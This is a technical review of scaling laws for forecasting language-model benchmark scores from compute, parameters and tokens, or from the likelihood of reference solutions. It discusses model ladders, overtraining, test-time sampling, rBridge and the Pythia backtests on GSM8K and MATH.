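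*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in an unusual architecture whose units communicate through discrete spikes. It refits one set of runs under three conventions for counting parameters. The exponent for the optimal model size is 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 under an intermediate convention and 0.56 with every parameter counted. All three fits are equally close, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.75 implies a model 178 times as large, while 0.56 implies one 48 times as large. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters at that scale, so the conventions give nearly the same count and the two recommendations cannot both be right.

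A forecaster should count parameters (N) the same way for the fitted models and the target, and leave very small models out of the fit if possible. Comparing exponents between papers that count parameters differently makes little sense.

### A ladder of small models

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, by Bhagia and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to forecast performance on individual benchmarks from N and D. Its targets were OLMo 2 models, which are open and were trained on far more than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter target was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 28 times that ratio.

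Bhagia and colleagues trained the ladder's 16 small models at four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings) and four durations (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). They used the same data mixture as for the targets and matched the learning-rate schedule to each run's length. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2 percent of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target and 1.3 percent of that used for the 13-billion-parameter target.

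In the first step of their two-stage forecast, the task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann law to this loss separately for each of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using the average of each run's last five checkpoints. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, they obtained

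task loss = 0.50 + 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26

The second step uses an S-shaped curve. Models of different sizes tended to fall on the same curve, even partway through training, so this step could use about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 runs.

Together, the HellaSwag formulas can predict different accuracies for models trained with the same compute, which a formula based on compute alone cannot do. A model with 12 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens both use 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. The fitted laws predict task losses of about 0.67 for the first and 0.69 for the second, which correspond to accuracies of about 83 and 79 percent.

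On four benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both targets came within about 2 points of the true accuracy. The MMLU forecasts missed by 0.6 and 0.3 points. The errors were largest on ARC-Challenge (10.4 and 11.1 points) and ARC-Easy (8 and 10 points). Bhagia and colleagues link the large errors to noise. Tasks whose loss varied more between the last checkpoints of a small model tended to have larger forecast errors, so a developer has some warning before training the target.

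They also used the same ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens. The whole ladder took 0.45 percent of the target model's compute, and its most compute-intensive run used nearly three orders of magnitude less than the target. Errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

All of this applies when the model's answer is taken to be the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. When the prompt lists the options and the model must pick a letter, small models score at chance. To forecast MMLU in that format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the first quarter to half of the target model's own training.

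### Replacing N and D with compute

In an appendix, Bhagia and colleagues compared compute directly with parameters and tokens. They replaced N and D with C in the ladder's first step and fitted E + A/C^α to the same 16 models. The table gives the relative error in the predicted task loss.

| Benchmark | 7B, from N and D | 7B, from C | 13B, from N and D | 13B, from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
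| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 2.4% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 12.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Compute fitted the ladder models less closely than parameters and tokens did on every benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues also call its forecasts "generally worse", except on the two ARC tests. They are right by count, since compute did worse in 9 of the 16 comparisons, better in 6 and equally well in one. But compute did so much better on ARC that its average error is lower, at 4.4 against 5.2 percent for the smaller target and 5.9 against 6.6 percent for the larger.

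There is good reason to give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, where N and D clearly give better predictions, because each has more than 10,000 questions and little noise, while the ARC tests have 1,172 and 2,376. The fitted exponent on N may explain the error on ARC-Challenge. It is 0.79, about four times the value for HellaSwag. With an exponent that large, the size term is close to zero by 1.3 billion parameters, and the law predicts that a further increase in size alone can lower the task loss by at most about 0.05. The target models did better than that. The compute law avoids this error because it has no separate size term.

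The comparison supports treating parameters and tokens as separate covariates when the measurements are precise, but with noisy measurements the extra coefficients can fit the noise and make the forecast worse.

### Overtrained models

Developers who want to save on running costs often overtrain a model, or train it well past the compute-optimal number of tokens. Meta's Llama-2-7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, this model was about a quarter of the optimal size for its compute. With the exponents used above, it matched an optimal model trained with about 58 percent as much compute. A company that expects to serve billions of queries may find the extra training compute worthwhile.

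Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) studied such models in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They simplified the Hoffmann law by assuming that β = γ and rewrote it in terms of compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. Since N = √(C/(cM)) and D = √(CM/c), the law becomes

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = β/2

For any fixed ratio M, this law depends only on compute. Changing M alters only the prefactor, so different ratios give parallel lines on log-log axes (after subtracting E). A developer can overtrain all its small models to the same degree as the planned model and extrapolate in compute alone, or vary M and estimate how the prefactor changes.

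Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. From experiments that used 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the Chinchilla ratio. They also predicted the average error rate over 17 benchmarks, but needed experiments within a factor of 20 of the target's compute. The average is easier to predict than the separate benchmarks that Bhagia and colleagues forecast, because prediction errors on different tasks partly cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the tasks required the model to generate a solution.

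Gadre's overtraining measure varies as the inverse square of Schaeffer and colleagues' r, although they describe r as its inverse. At fixed compute, a model a tenth of the optimal size is trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens, so its ratio of tokens to parameters, M, is 100 times the optimal one.

### Adding the number of attempts

If a developer plans to sample many answers per problem, the best training split changes again, because a small model can make more attempts for the same cost. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, call their laws for this case Train-to-Test laws. The simpler one adds a term to the Hoffmann law for the number of attempts, k:

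average of −log(pass-at-k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ + G/k^δ

Like OpenAI, Roberts and colleagues take the logarithm for each problem before averaging. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, so k attempts take about 2Nk operations per token. An inference budget of 140 billion operations per token allows one attempt with a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 attempts with a 1-billion-parameter model. They then search for the N, D and k that give the lowest predicted error within the training and inference budgets.

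A second version predicts pass-at-k itself. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates pass-at-k when p is a benchmark average, so Roberts and colleagues assume that success rates across problems follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean and spread both depend on the loss predicted from N and D.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, on eight tasks simple enough for models that small. Both versions recommend much smaller models than the Chinchilla rule does, trained on far more tokens per parameter. Among the trained models, with equal training compute and an inference budget of 2 billion operations per token, the best overtrained model beat the best model near the Chinchilla ratio on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and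 scored 49.9 percent, while the other had 455 million and scored 27.3 percent. On some tasks both scores were very low, such as 0.14 and 0.07 percent on ARC-Easy.

Roberts and colleagues refitted both laws to 85 models near the usual ratios and predicted the results of the overtrained models. The relative errors were 2.8 percent for the first version and 8.4 percent for the second, and both versions' predictions were somewhat too optimistic. This tests whether the laws extend to new ratios of tokens to parameters, an extrapolation that is impossible with a compute law. It does not test whether they extend to more compute, because the overtrained models fall within the same compute range, up to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. Roberts and colleagues nonetheless extend their recommendations to 10^25 FLOP, five and a half orders of magnitude further.

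The additive term for k is also doubtful over a wide range of k. It implies that going from one attempt to 100 lowers −log(pass-at-k) by the same amount for every model. But a model that succeeds on 90 percent of first attempts starts at about 0.1, so its value cannot fall as far as a weak model's can. Krajewski and colleagues needed a term for the interaction between k and compute, and Schaeffer and colleagues fit new coefficients for each k. The version based on the Beta distribution avoids this problem, but it has ten coefficients.

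### Five coefficients and the models they need

The five coefficients of the law in N and D need more than five models, and those models must vary N and D independently. If every run has 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and the law becomes

y = E + A/N^β + (B/20^γ)/N^γ

When β and γ are close, the size and token terms have almost the same shape, and many combinations of A and B fit equally well. To estimate A and B separately, a developer has to train some models solely for that purpose, at token-to-parameter ratios that use compute inefficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models, while Gadre and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues each used more than 100.

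Bhagia and colleagues used only 16 models, and some of their fits show signs of too little data. The exponent on ARC-Challenge was steep, and the irreducible error for CommonsenseQA came out at zero to two decimal places. When they merged both steps into one formula with seven coefficients, the fitted curve for CommonsenseQA did not depend on model size.

Checkpoints from partway through training provide extra data points without additional training runs, but they are not equivalent to finished models. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss, and a checkpoint saved halfway through predates that reduction. Bhagia and colleagues therefore used only the ends of their runs to fit the law in N and D, but Schaeffer and colleagues used intermediate Pythia checkpoints because the family has only a few model sizes.

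Outsiders also need to know N and D for every model in the fit, and many companies publish neither. An analyst can sometimes estimate total compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but cannot tell from that estimate how the developer divided the compute between N and D.

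## The case for the likelihood of reference solutions

Anyone who can run a model and read its token probabilities can measure the likelihood it assigns to a text, even if the developer never disclosed N or D. The argument for using this likelihood as a covariate is that a model's abilities depend on what it learned, while compute, parameters and tokens only measure what went into training it. Two models with the same N and D can differ because one had better data. A checkpoint saved halfway through a long run, before the learning rate comes down, can differ from a finished model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. A scaling law that uses only N and D makes the same prediction for both models in each pair. The probability a model assigns to a correct solution already reflects the data, the schedule and the split between parameters and tokens, so the law needs no separate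 term for any of them.

Likelihood also changes measurably when pass rates are too low to show a trend. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, during training. The accuracy was so noisy that the fitted trend sloped downward, although larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. The small model's loss on the reference solutions fell smoothly over the same run.

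Likelihood also takes much less compute to measure. For each of 128 GSM8K problems, Schaeffer and colleagues drew at least 16,384 attempts from every Pythia checkpoint, and up to twice as many when successes were rare, for a total of about 500 million. The 12-billion-parameter model took about 36 seconds to generate 128 attempts on one A100 GPU, so a single checkpoint of that size needed at least about 164 GPU-hours. Measuring the reference likelihood takes one pass over 128 short texts. This should take less than a minute, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of generating them one by one.

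(Their published estimate for all the GSM8K sampling, at least 81,000 GPU-hours, looks ten times too high. The calculation uses 320,000 attempts per problem where the accompanying text says 32,000. The larger number would imply almost 3 billion attempts in total.)

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

The idea of predicting scores from likelihood grew out of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a study of multiple-choice tests. Loss on ordinary text follows smooth scaling laws, but accuracy on individual benchmarks often does not. The study examines where this regularity disappears in the calculation that leads from loss to accuracy.

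The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option's text. Exponentiating this gives the text's probability among all the texts the model could have produced. Dividing that by the summed probabilities of the listed options gives the correct option's share. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

For each question, the study measured how strongly each of these quantities correlated with training compute across the models in a family. It covered twelve benchmarks and five model families, including Pythia. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. Converting the log-likelihood into a probability did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of questions above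 0.75 to 40 percent, and converting the result into accuracy reduced it further. The quantities ranked in the same order in at least 82 percent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

The damage comes from the wrong options. If the correct option has a 40 percent share on a four-option question, the model gets the question right when the other three have 20 percent each and wrong when one of them has the whole remaining 60 percent. A model can therefore improve on the correct answer and still lose the mark, as in this invented example:

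| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 10^(−6) | 10^(−4) |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 10^(−7) | 2 × 10^(−4) |
| Probability of each of the other two | 10^(−7) | 10^(−5) |
| Share of the correct option | 77% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

A larger model may assign a hundred times as much probability to the correct answer and still choose a wrong one, because it has also learned that the wrong one is plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together with compute, but among questions where the correct option has the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varies by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over a benchmark doesn't remove the problem, because accuracy depends on which option is most probable on each question, and the average doesn't show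 that. The Brier score didn't help much either. It is smoother than accuracy because it replaces the all-or-nothing mark with squared differences between each option's share of the probability and the right answer, but it still depends on the wrong options.

This is good evidence about where multiple-choice scores lose their correlation with scale, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast from likelihood. A high rank correlation shows that a quantity usually rises with compute, but not what curve it follows. Each correlation also uses only 6 to 13 models. The study includes no backtest, a limitation acknowledged in its appendix.

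### Generated solutions

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of a few fixed wrong answers, which makes it hard to forecast. Pass-at-k avoids this problem because it has no list of wrong options and counts any correct text the model produces. Schaeffer and colleagues stress this difference in their 2025 paper on pass rates.

But letting the model write its own answer creates a new gap between likelihood and score. Unlike a multiple-choice question, where the correct option is one known text, a math problem can have many correct solutions. The pass rate is the sum of all their probabilities, and the benchmark supplies only one of them.

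The likelihood of the reference solution is a lower bound on pass-at-1 in the Pythia experiments, as long as the grader accepts the reference. The experiments used a sampling temperature of 1, so the model drew each token with exactly the probability it assigned to it, and the chance of reproducing the reference word for word equals its likelihood. This bound is nearly useless in practice, because any particular long solution is extremely improbable. If the likelihood of the reference is a useful covariate, it must be because it correlates with the probability of the other correct solutions.

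### The reference-likelihood law

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether it does by fitting

−log(pass-at-k) = ξ₀ + K₀·[−log(GoldProb)]^κ

GoldProb is the average probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's reference solutions ("gold references" in the paper). The law's three coefficients (the irreducible error ξ₀, the prefactor K₀ and the exponent κ) all vary with k. The compute law also has three coefficients, and the law in N and D has five.

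The exponent is positive, because this covariate shrinks as models get better. Training compute can grow forever, but −log(GoldProb) can't fall below 0, where the model would reproduce every reference solution with certainty and the predicted error would be ξ₀. Suppose, for illustration, that ξ₀ = 0, K₀ = 0.01 and κ = 1.5:

| −log(GoldProb) | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.65 | 1% |
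| 40 | 2.53 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 41% |

The left column is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At 60 nats, the average reference solution has a probability of about 10^(−26), yet the model solves one problem in a hundred.

On the Pythia models, the reference-likelihood law fitted GSM8K pass rates visibly more closely than the compute law did. This is expected, because Pythia checkpoints differ so much in tokens per parameter, and two checkpoints with equal compute but different abilities usually have different reference likelihoods. As the number of attempts k increased, ξ₀ fell toward zero and κ rose, bringing the reference-likelihood law close to a pure power law. Its coefficients also settled much earlier than those of the other two laws, after fits to models with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, although a forecaster must still predict the target's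 reference likelihood.

### Averaging probabilities or logarithms

The paper is inconsistent about how it averages likelihoods across problems, and the choice matters a great deal. The equation that defines GoldProb takes the arithmetic mean of the reference solutions' probabilities, and the logarithm comes afterward. An earlier version of the paper describes the same calculation in words. The current version keeps the equation, but its text describes an average log-likelihood, which means taking the logarithm for each problem before averaging.

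Take a benchmark with two problems whose reference solutions have log-likelihoods of −20 and −60. Averaging the probabilities gives

−log[(e^(−20) + e^(−60))/2] = 20.7

while averaging the logarithms gives 40. In the first calculation the harder problem counts for nothing except in the divisor. If a better model raises its log-likelihood from −60 to −40, the first average stays at 20.7 and the second falls from 40 to 30.

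With more problems, the imbalance gets worse. Suppose the most likely of 128 reference solutions has a log-likelihood of −20 and all the others are below −30. The negative logarithm of the average probability is then about 24.9, which is 20 plus the natural logarithm of 128. The other 127 solutions together change the result by less than 0.01.

The most likely solution will often be the shortest. At 0.84 nats per token, a 50-token solution has a log-likelihood of −42 and a 200-token solution has −168, so the short one is about 10^55 times as probable even though the model predicts both equally well per token. A law fitted to the average likelihood could therefore depend on how well the models predict a handful of short solutions. With an average of the log-likelihoods, every problem affects the result, but long solutions affect it most because they contribute more nats. Dividing each log-likelihood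 by the length of the solution removes that effect. Bhagia and colleagues did this when they defined task loss per byte for their ladder of small models.

Averaging the probabilities has some merit, because the pass rate on the other side of the equation is also averaged over problems before the logarithm is taken. With one attempt per problem, easy problems dominate both averages. The two no longer match at k = 10,000, where nearly every model solves the easy problems and differences in pass-at-k come from the hard ones, while the covariate still depends on the solutions that were most likely to begin with.

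Schaeffer and colleagues probably computed what the equation shows, since the earlier wording agrees with it, but confirming this would require the code that produced the fits. Anyone repeating the work should try both averages, because they would give different coefficients and possibly a different answer on how stable those coefficients are.

### References written by stronger models

Benchmark creators wrote their reference solutions to explain or check answers, not to measure small models. Koh and colleagues argue that this makes many of the solutions poorly suited to measuring them. A small model has trouble with text unlike its training data, so its loss on an oddly formatted solution is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The researchers found that reference texts with high loss gave signals at least as noisy as accuracy.

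Their method, rBridge, replaces the supplied reference with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step solution that a frontier model writes for the same problem, and scores only the reasoning. An earlier method, ScalingBench, also scored the final answer and stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct", which rarely occur in training text. On MATH500, scoring the reasoning alone gave better predictions. Across five benchmarks, switching from the supplied references to the traces lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss by 74.7 percent. Generating the traces cost less than $10 per benchmark.

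The method then multiplies the small model's loss on each token by the probability the frontier model gives that token, on the theory that a strong model gives higher probabilities to the steps a solution requires than to layout and phrasing. The two models usually divide text into different tokens, so Koh and colleagues give each letter the probability of the frontier token that contains it, then average over the letters of the small model's token. If a six-letter token covers two three-letter frontier tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, its weight is 0.8. Finally, they rescale the weights so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

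rBridge uses this likelihood differently from the law above. It takes the weighted loss of a small model, the proxy, and uses it to predict the score of a larger one, the target. Koh and colleagues trained both on the same data and compared them at 15 points, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They then fitted a curve from the proxy's loss to the target's score, choosing among four simple shapes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target's score that the curve explains, for a proxy with 1 billion parameters and a target with 13 billion.

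| Benchmark | Proxy's accuracy or pass rate | Loss on supplied answer | Loss on frontier trace | Weighted loss on trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

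The average rises from 0.49 with the supplied answers to 0.87 with the traces. Almost all of the gain comes from the bottom three rows, which are multiple-choice tests whose answer keys name an option and contain no reasoning. On GSM8K, MATH500 and HumanEval, which supply a worked solution or a working program, the supplied text did nearly as well as the traces by this measure. On GSM8K, though, the traces still cut the average error on held-out points from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points. GSM8K's own solutions are therefore somewhat worse for prediction than a frontier model's, but far better than the small model's accuracy, which is reassuring for the reference-likelihood law that uses them.

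The weighting improves the predictions only slightly. It raised the average R² from 0.867 to 0.874 and lowered the average error from 1.46 to 1.38 points. With a 32-billion-parameter target, R² went from 0.820 to 0.826. The largest gain, from 0.820 to 0.846, came when the 13-billion-parameter target was fine-tuned before the test. Someone who wanted a simpler method could therefore leave the weights out, although Koh and colleagues say every component plays an important role.

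These errors also mostly measure interpolation rather than extrapolation. Koh and colleagues repeatedly fitted the curve to four-fifths of the points and tested it on the rest, so most of the test points lay between points used in the fit. Every fit also needed scores from the target model, so someone had to train that model first.

### Choosing training data by likelihood

The trained target becomes useful when a developer wants to compare datasets. After fitting the curve once, the developer can train only a small model on each new dataset and use the curve to predict a large model's score. Koh and colleagues tried this on a second dataset, using a proxy with 1 billion parameters and a target with 7 billion, each trained on a trillion tokens.

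| Benchmark | Target's score, first dataset | Target's score, second dataset | rBridge forecast for second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

The forecasts were off by 2.5 points on average and ranked the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks. Without the weighting, they were off by 3.4 points and ranked the datasets correctly on four. Assuming that the second dataset would score the same as the first would have given an error of 5.0 points, twice that of the weighted forecasts. The weighted forecasts' rankings were only slightly better than always choosing the first dataset, which would have been right on four of the five benchmarks.

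In a larger test, Koh and colleagues ranked 25 datasets using much smaller proxies, with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters, and a 1.2-billion-parameter target. They followed the protocol of the earlier DataDecide project, which scores a method by its decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs it puts in the right order. Random guessing gets about 50 percent. They used only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA because models this small learn nothing measurable about competition mathematics.

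This experiment also compared rBridge directly with plain accuracy and four other likelihood metrics: the probability of the correct option, its share among the listed options, the total probability of all the options, and the margin of the correct option over the wrong ones. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8 percent, so it put almost one pair in five in the wrong order. The other metrics needed between 100 and 733 times as much compute to match it. The advantage was clearest for the proxy that used the least compute, which had 3.7 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to train. At that size, plain accuracy and the share of the correct option did no better than chance.

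The option's share failed here, which fits the multiple-choice study's finding that it correlates with scale much less well than the raw probability does. But the rival metrics all score only the answer, while rBridge scores a page of reasoning. Averaging over many more token predictions would by itself make the measurement less noisy, and the experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of testing the right skill.

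### Why one solution should represent the others

A math problem has an enormous number of valid solutions, because a solver can reorder the steps, rename the quantities or reword the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues call it perhaps surprising that the likelihood of a single reference solution predicts the pass rate, because that solution has no obvious connection to what the model is likely to write.

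A little algebra shows how much there is to explain. For a single problem, let p be the probability of the reference solution and let M be the combined probability of all correct solutions divided by p. Then

−log(pass-at-1) = −log p − log M

When Hu and colleagues derived a power law for pass rates, they assumed that one correct answer was much more likely than the rest. This makes M, the ratio of pass-at-1 to the reference solution's likelihood, about 1. For worked solutions, M is extremely large. But if M were the same for every model, each one-nat increase in the reference's log-likelihood would still lower −log(pass-at-1) by one nat.

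The gap between the reference's log-likelihood and the log pass rate can't be the same for every model. If the invented coefficients from earlier applied to a single problem, the strongest model would give the reference 10^17 times the probability that the weakest does, a gain of 40 nats. It would solve the problem only 43 times as often, which lowers −log(pass rate) by less than 4. Much the same is true of real solutions a hundred tokens long. Most of what a model gains on the reference must come from predicting its wording and layout, and only a small part from solving the problem more often.

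The most likely explanation for the correlation is that, among models trained on the same data, as the Pythia models were, those that predict mathematical prose better also tend to do arithmetic better. If so, the reference solution serves as a sample of competent reasoning, and its correctness matters less. In rBridge, Koh and colleagues kept the frontier model's traces even when it got the problem wrong, because removing those traces made hardly any difference in preliminary tests. This is only weak support for the explanation, since frontier models make few mistakes on most of these benchmarks.

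If that explanation is right, the correlation should weaken whenever a model gets better at predicting the solutions' wording without getting better at reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues ask how far to trust the indicator, "especially under optimization pressure". A developer who picks training data for its effect on reference likelihood may select more text in the style of the benchmark's solutions, and reference likelihood would then improve faster than the pass rate. Training on the solutions themselves, by accident or on purpose, is the extreme case.

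Nobody has directly tested whether the reference-likelihood law holds when training data is selected to raise that likelihood. The nearest evidence is rBridge's forecast for CommonsenseQA, which was almost 10 points too high when the training data changed, even though nobody had chosen the new data to raise the likelihood. A proper test would be to select data for this purpose, train a large model on it, and check whether the pass rate rose as much as the law predicted.

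## The three laws fitted to the same models

Forecast errors from different studies are hard to compare because each study chose its own models, benchmarks and extrapolation distance. In a paper posted in September 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues removed most of these differences by fitting three laws to the same pass rates. One law uses compute, one uses parameters (N) and tokens (D), and one uses reference likelihood. On GSM8K, the three laws forecast the target model about equally well, but the coefficients of the reference-likelihood law stabilized much earlier. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, that advantage disappeared.

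### The checkpoints and the problems

The models all came from the Pythia family, trained on The Pile, a public collection of text. Schaeffer and colleagues used eight checkpoints of each size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their text counts eight sizes but their table of sampling times lists nine, so there are at most 72 data points, spread over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

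They then removed the most overtrained checkpoints, which earlier research had flagged as abnormal because small Pythia models can get worse late in training. This probably helped the compute law and the law in N and D more than the reference-likelihood law. The first two always predict improvement with more training, so they cannot describe a decline. A model that gets worse may also assign less probability to the reference solutions, so the likelihood law could still predict its performance correctly.

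They drew 128 problems at random from each benchmark, as many as their budget allowed. They sampled at least 16,384 attempts per problem, enough to estimate pass-at-10,000. If fewer than ten of those attempts succeeded, they continued until the tenth success or until 32,768 attempts. They report about 500 million attempts for GSM8K and 400 million for MATH. Both exceed 302 million, the most this rule allows for 72 checkpoints, so the totals may include attempts from an earlier round of sampling.

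Even with 32,768 attempts per problem, the estimates for k = 10,000 are rough on the hardest problems. If a checkpoint never solves a problem, its estimated pass-at-10,000 is zero, but a single success raises the estimate to 31 percent.

### How the backtest works

The backtest's only target is the 12-billion-parameter model after its full 300 billion tokens (2.16 × 10^22 FLOP). For each law and each value of k, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the checkpoints under a compute cap, put the target's covariate into the fitted law, and recorded the relative error of the prediction. They then raised the cap and repeated the fit, which also showed when the coefficients stopped changing.

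For example, the first version of the paper fitted the compute law to all the GSM8K checkpoints. For one attempt, the fit gave an irreducible error of about 2, a prefactor of about 1,000 and an exponent of 0.12. At the target's compute, the law gives 2 + 1,000 × (2.16 × 10^22)^(−0.12), or about 4.1, which corresponds to a pass rate of 1.7 percent. If the actual value were 4.1 and a fit to checkpoints trained with less compute predicted 4.5, the relative error would be 10 percent.

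The cap is always on training compute, whichever covariate the law uses. Predictions from the reference-likelihood law require the likelihood measured on the target itself, so for that law the backtest tests only the link from likelihood to pass rate.

A low cap excludes other checkpoints as well as the large models' final ones. The table shows the maximum number of tokens a checkpoint can have been trained on while staying under the cap, calculated with the 6ND rule.

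| Cap as a share of the target's compute | 14M parameters | 1B parameters | 12B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | all 300 billion | all 300 billion | 30 billion |
| 1/100 | all 300 billion | 36 billion | 3 billion |
| 1/1,000 | 257 billion | 3.6 billion | 300 million |
| 1/100,000 | 2.6 billion | 36 million | 3 million |

At one hundredth of the target's compute, only the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models could have finished training, and their final checkpoints are among the most likely to have been removed as overtrained. A forecast over two orders of magnitude therefore relies mostly on models stopped partway through training. A forecast over five orders relies on tiny models and on larger ones that have barely started training.

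### Results on GSM8K

The table summarizes the GSM8K results. Distances are in orders of magnitude of compute below the target, and they are approximate readings from plots.

| | Compute | N and D | Reference likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients to fit for each k | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| In-range fit | Loosest | Tighter than compute | Tighter than compute |
| Distance at which coefficients settle | 1.5–2.5 | 1.5–2.5 | About 5 |
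| Forecast error at small k | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Forecast error at large k | Similar to N and D | Similar to compute | Slightly higher |

The compute law's error fell as the cap rose, then leveled off. With 1 or 100 attempts, it leveled off at about 10 percent once the fit included checkpoints within two orders of magnitude of the target. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders, and the error leveled off at a higher value, below 100 percent. The law in N and D became reliable at 2 to 2.5 orders from the target, at best a small improvement over the compute law.

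The predictions for one attempt are accurate enough to be useful. On the first version's fitted curve, −log(pass-at-1) is about 5.6 at one hundredth of the target's compute and 4.1 at the target. Predicting no improvement from the extra compute would give an error of nearly 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the compute law.

Separating N from D improved the overall fit, but this law still had comparatively large relative errors on the checkpoints with the most compute, even when the fit included them. This may be partly because −log(pass-at-k) is smallest for the best models, so the same absolute error is a larger relative error. The less-trained checkpoints may also dominate the fit, in which case the five coefficients would mainly reflect models unlike the target.

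The choice of target also limited how much this law could improve on one based on compute alone. The target was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, close to the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20, where knowing the split between N and D adds little. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, or 300 tokens per parameter, a law that accounts for the split might have given a clearly better forecast than the compute law.

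The reference-likelihood law differed most from the other two in how early its coefficients stabilized. At every k, its irreducible error, prefactor and exponent were close to their final values when the fit included only checkpoints with about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. The data span only those five orders of magnitude, so the coefficients were steady almost as soon as there were enough checkpoints to estimate them. The experiment cannot show whether they would have stayed steady over a wider range of compute.

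A plausible explanation is that reference likelihood already reflects the split between parameters and tokens. The mixture of splits changes as the cap rises, because the large models have seen very few tokens per parameter under a low cap and many more under a higher one. The compute law's coefficients would shift with that mixture, while the reference-likelihood law would be less affected because it is based on what each checkpoint had learned. The law in N and D can represent the mixture, but it has five coefficients to estimate from few points. This explanation fits the GSM8K results well but is harder to reconcile with those on MATH.

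### Forecast errors as pass rates

The same relative error in −log(pass-at-k) can correspond to very different errors in the pass rate, depending on the score. Suppose the true value is 3, a pass rate of 5 percent. A 10 percent error puts the prediction at 2.7 or 3.3, or pass rates of 6.7 and 3.7 percent. A developer would learn roughly how often the model succeeds, but could not distinguish a model that solves one problem in 15 from one that solves one in 27.

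Suppose the true value is 0.05, a pass rate of 95 percent. With an error of 100 percent, the prediction would be 0 or 0.1, which correspond to pass rates of 100 and 90 percent. The relative error is ten times as large as in the previous example, but the forecast is still right that the model will solve nearly everything.

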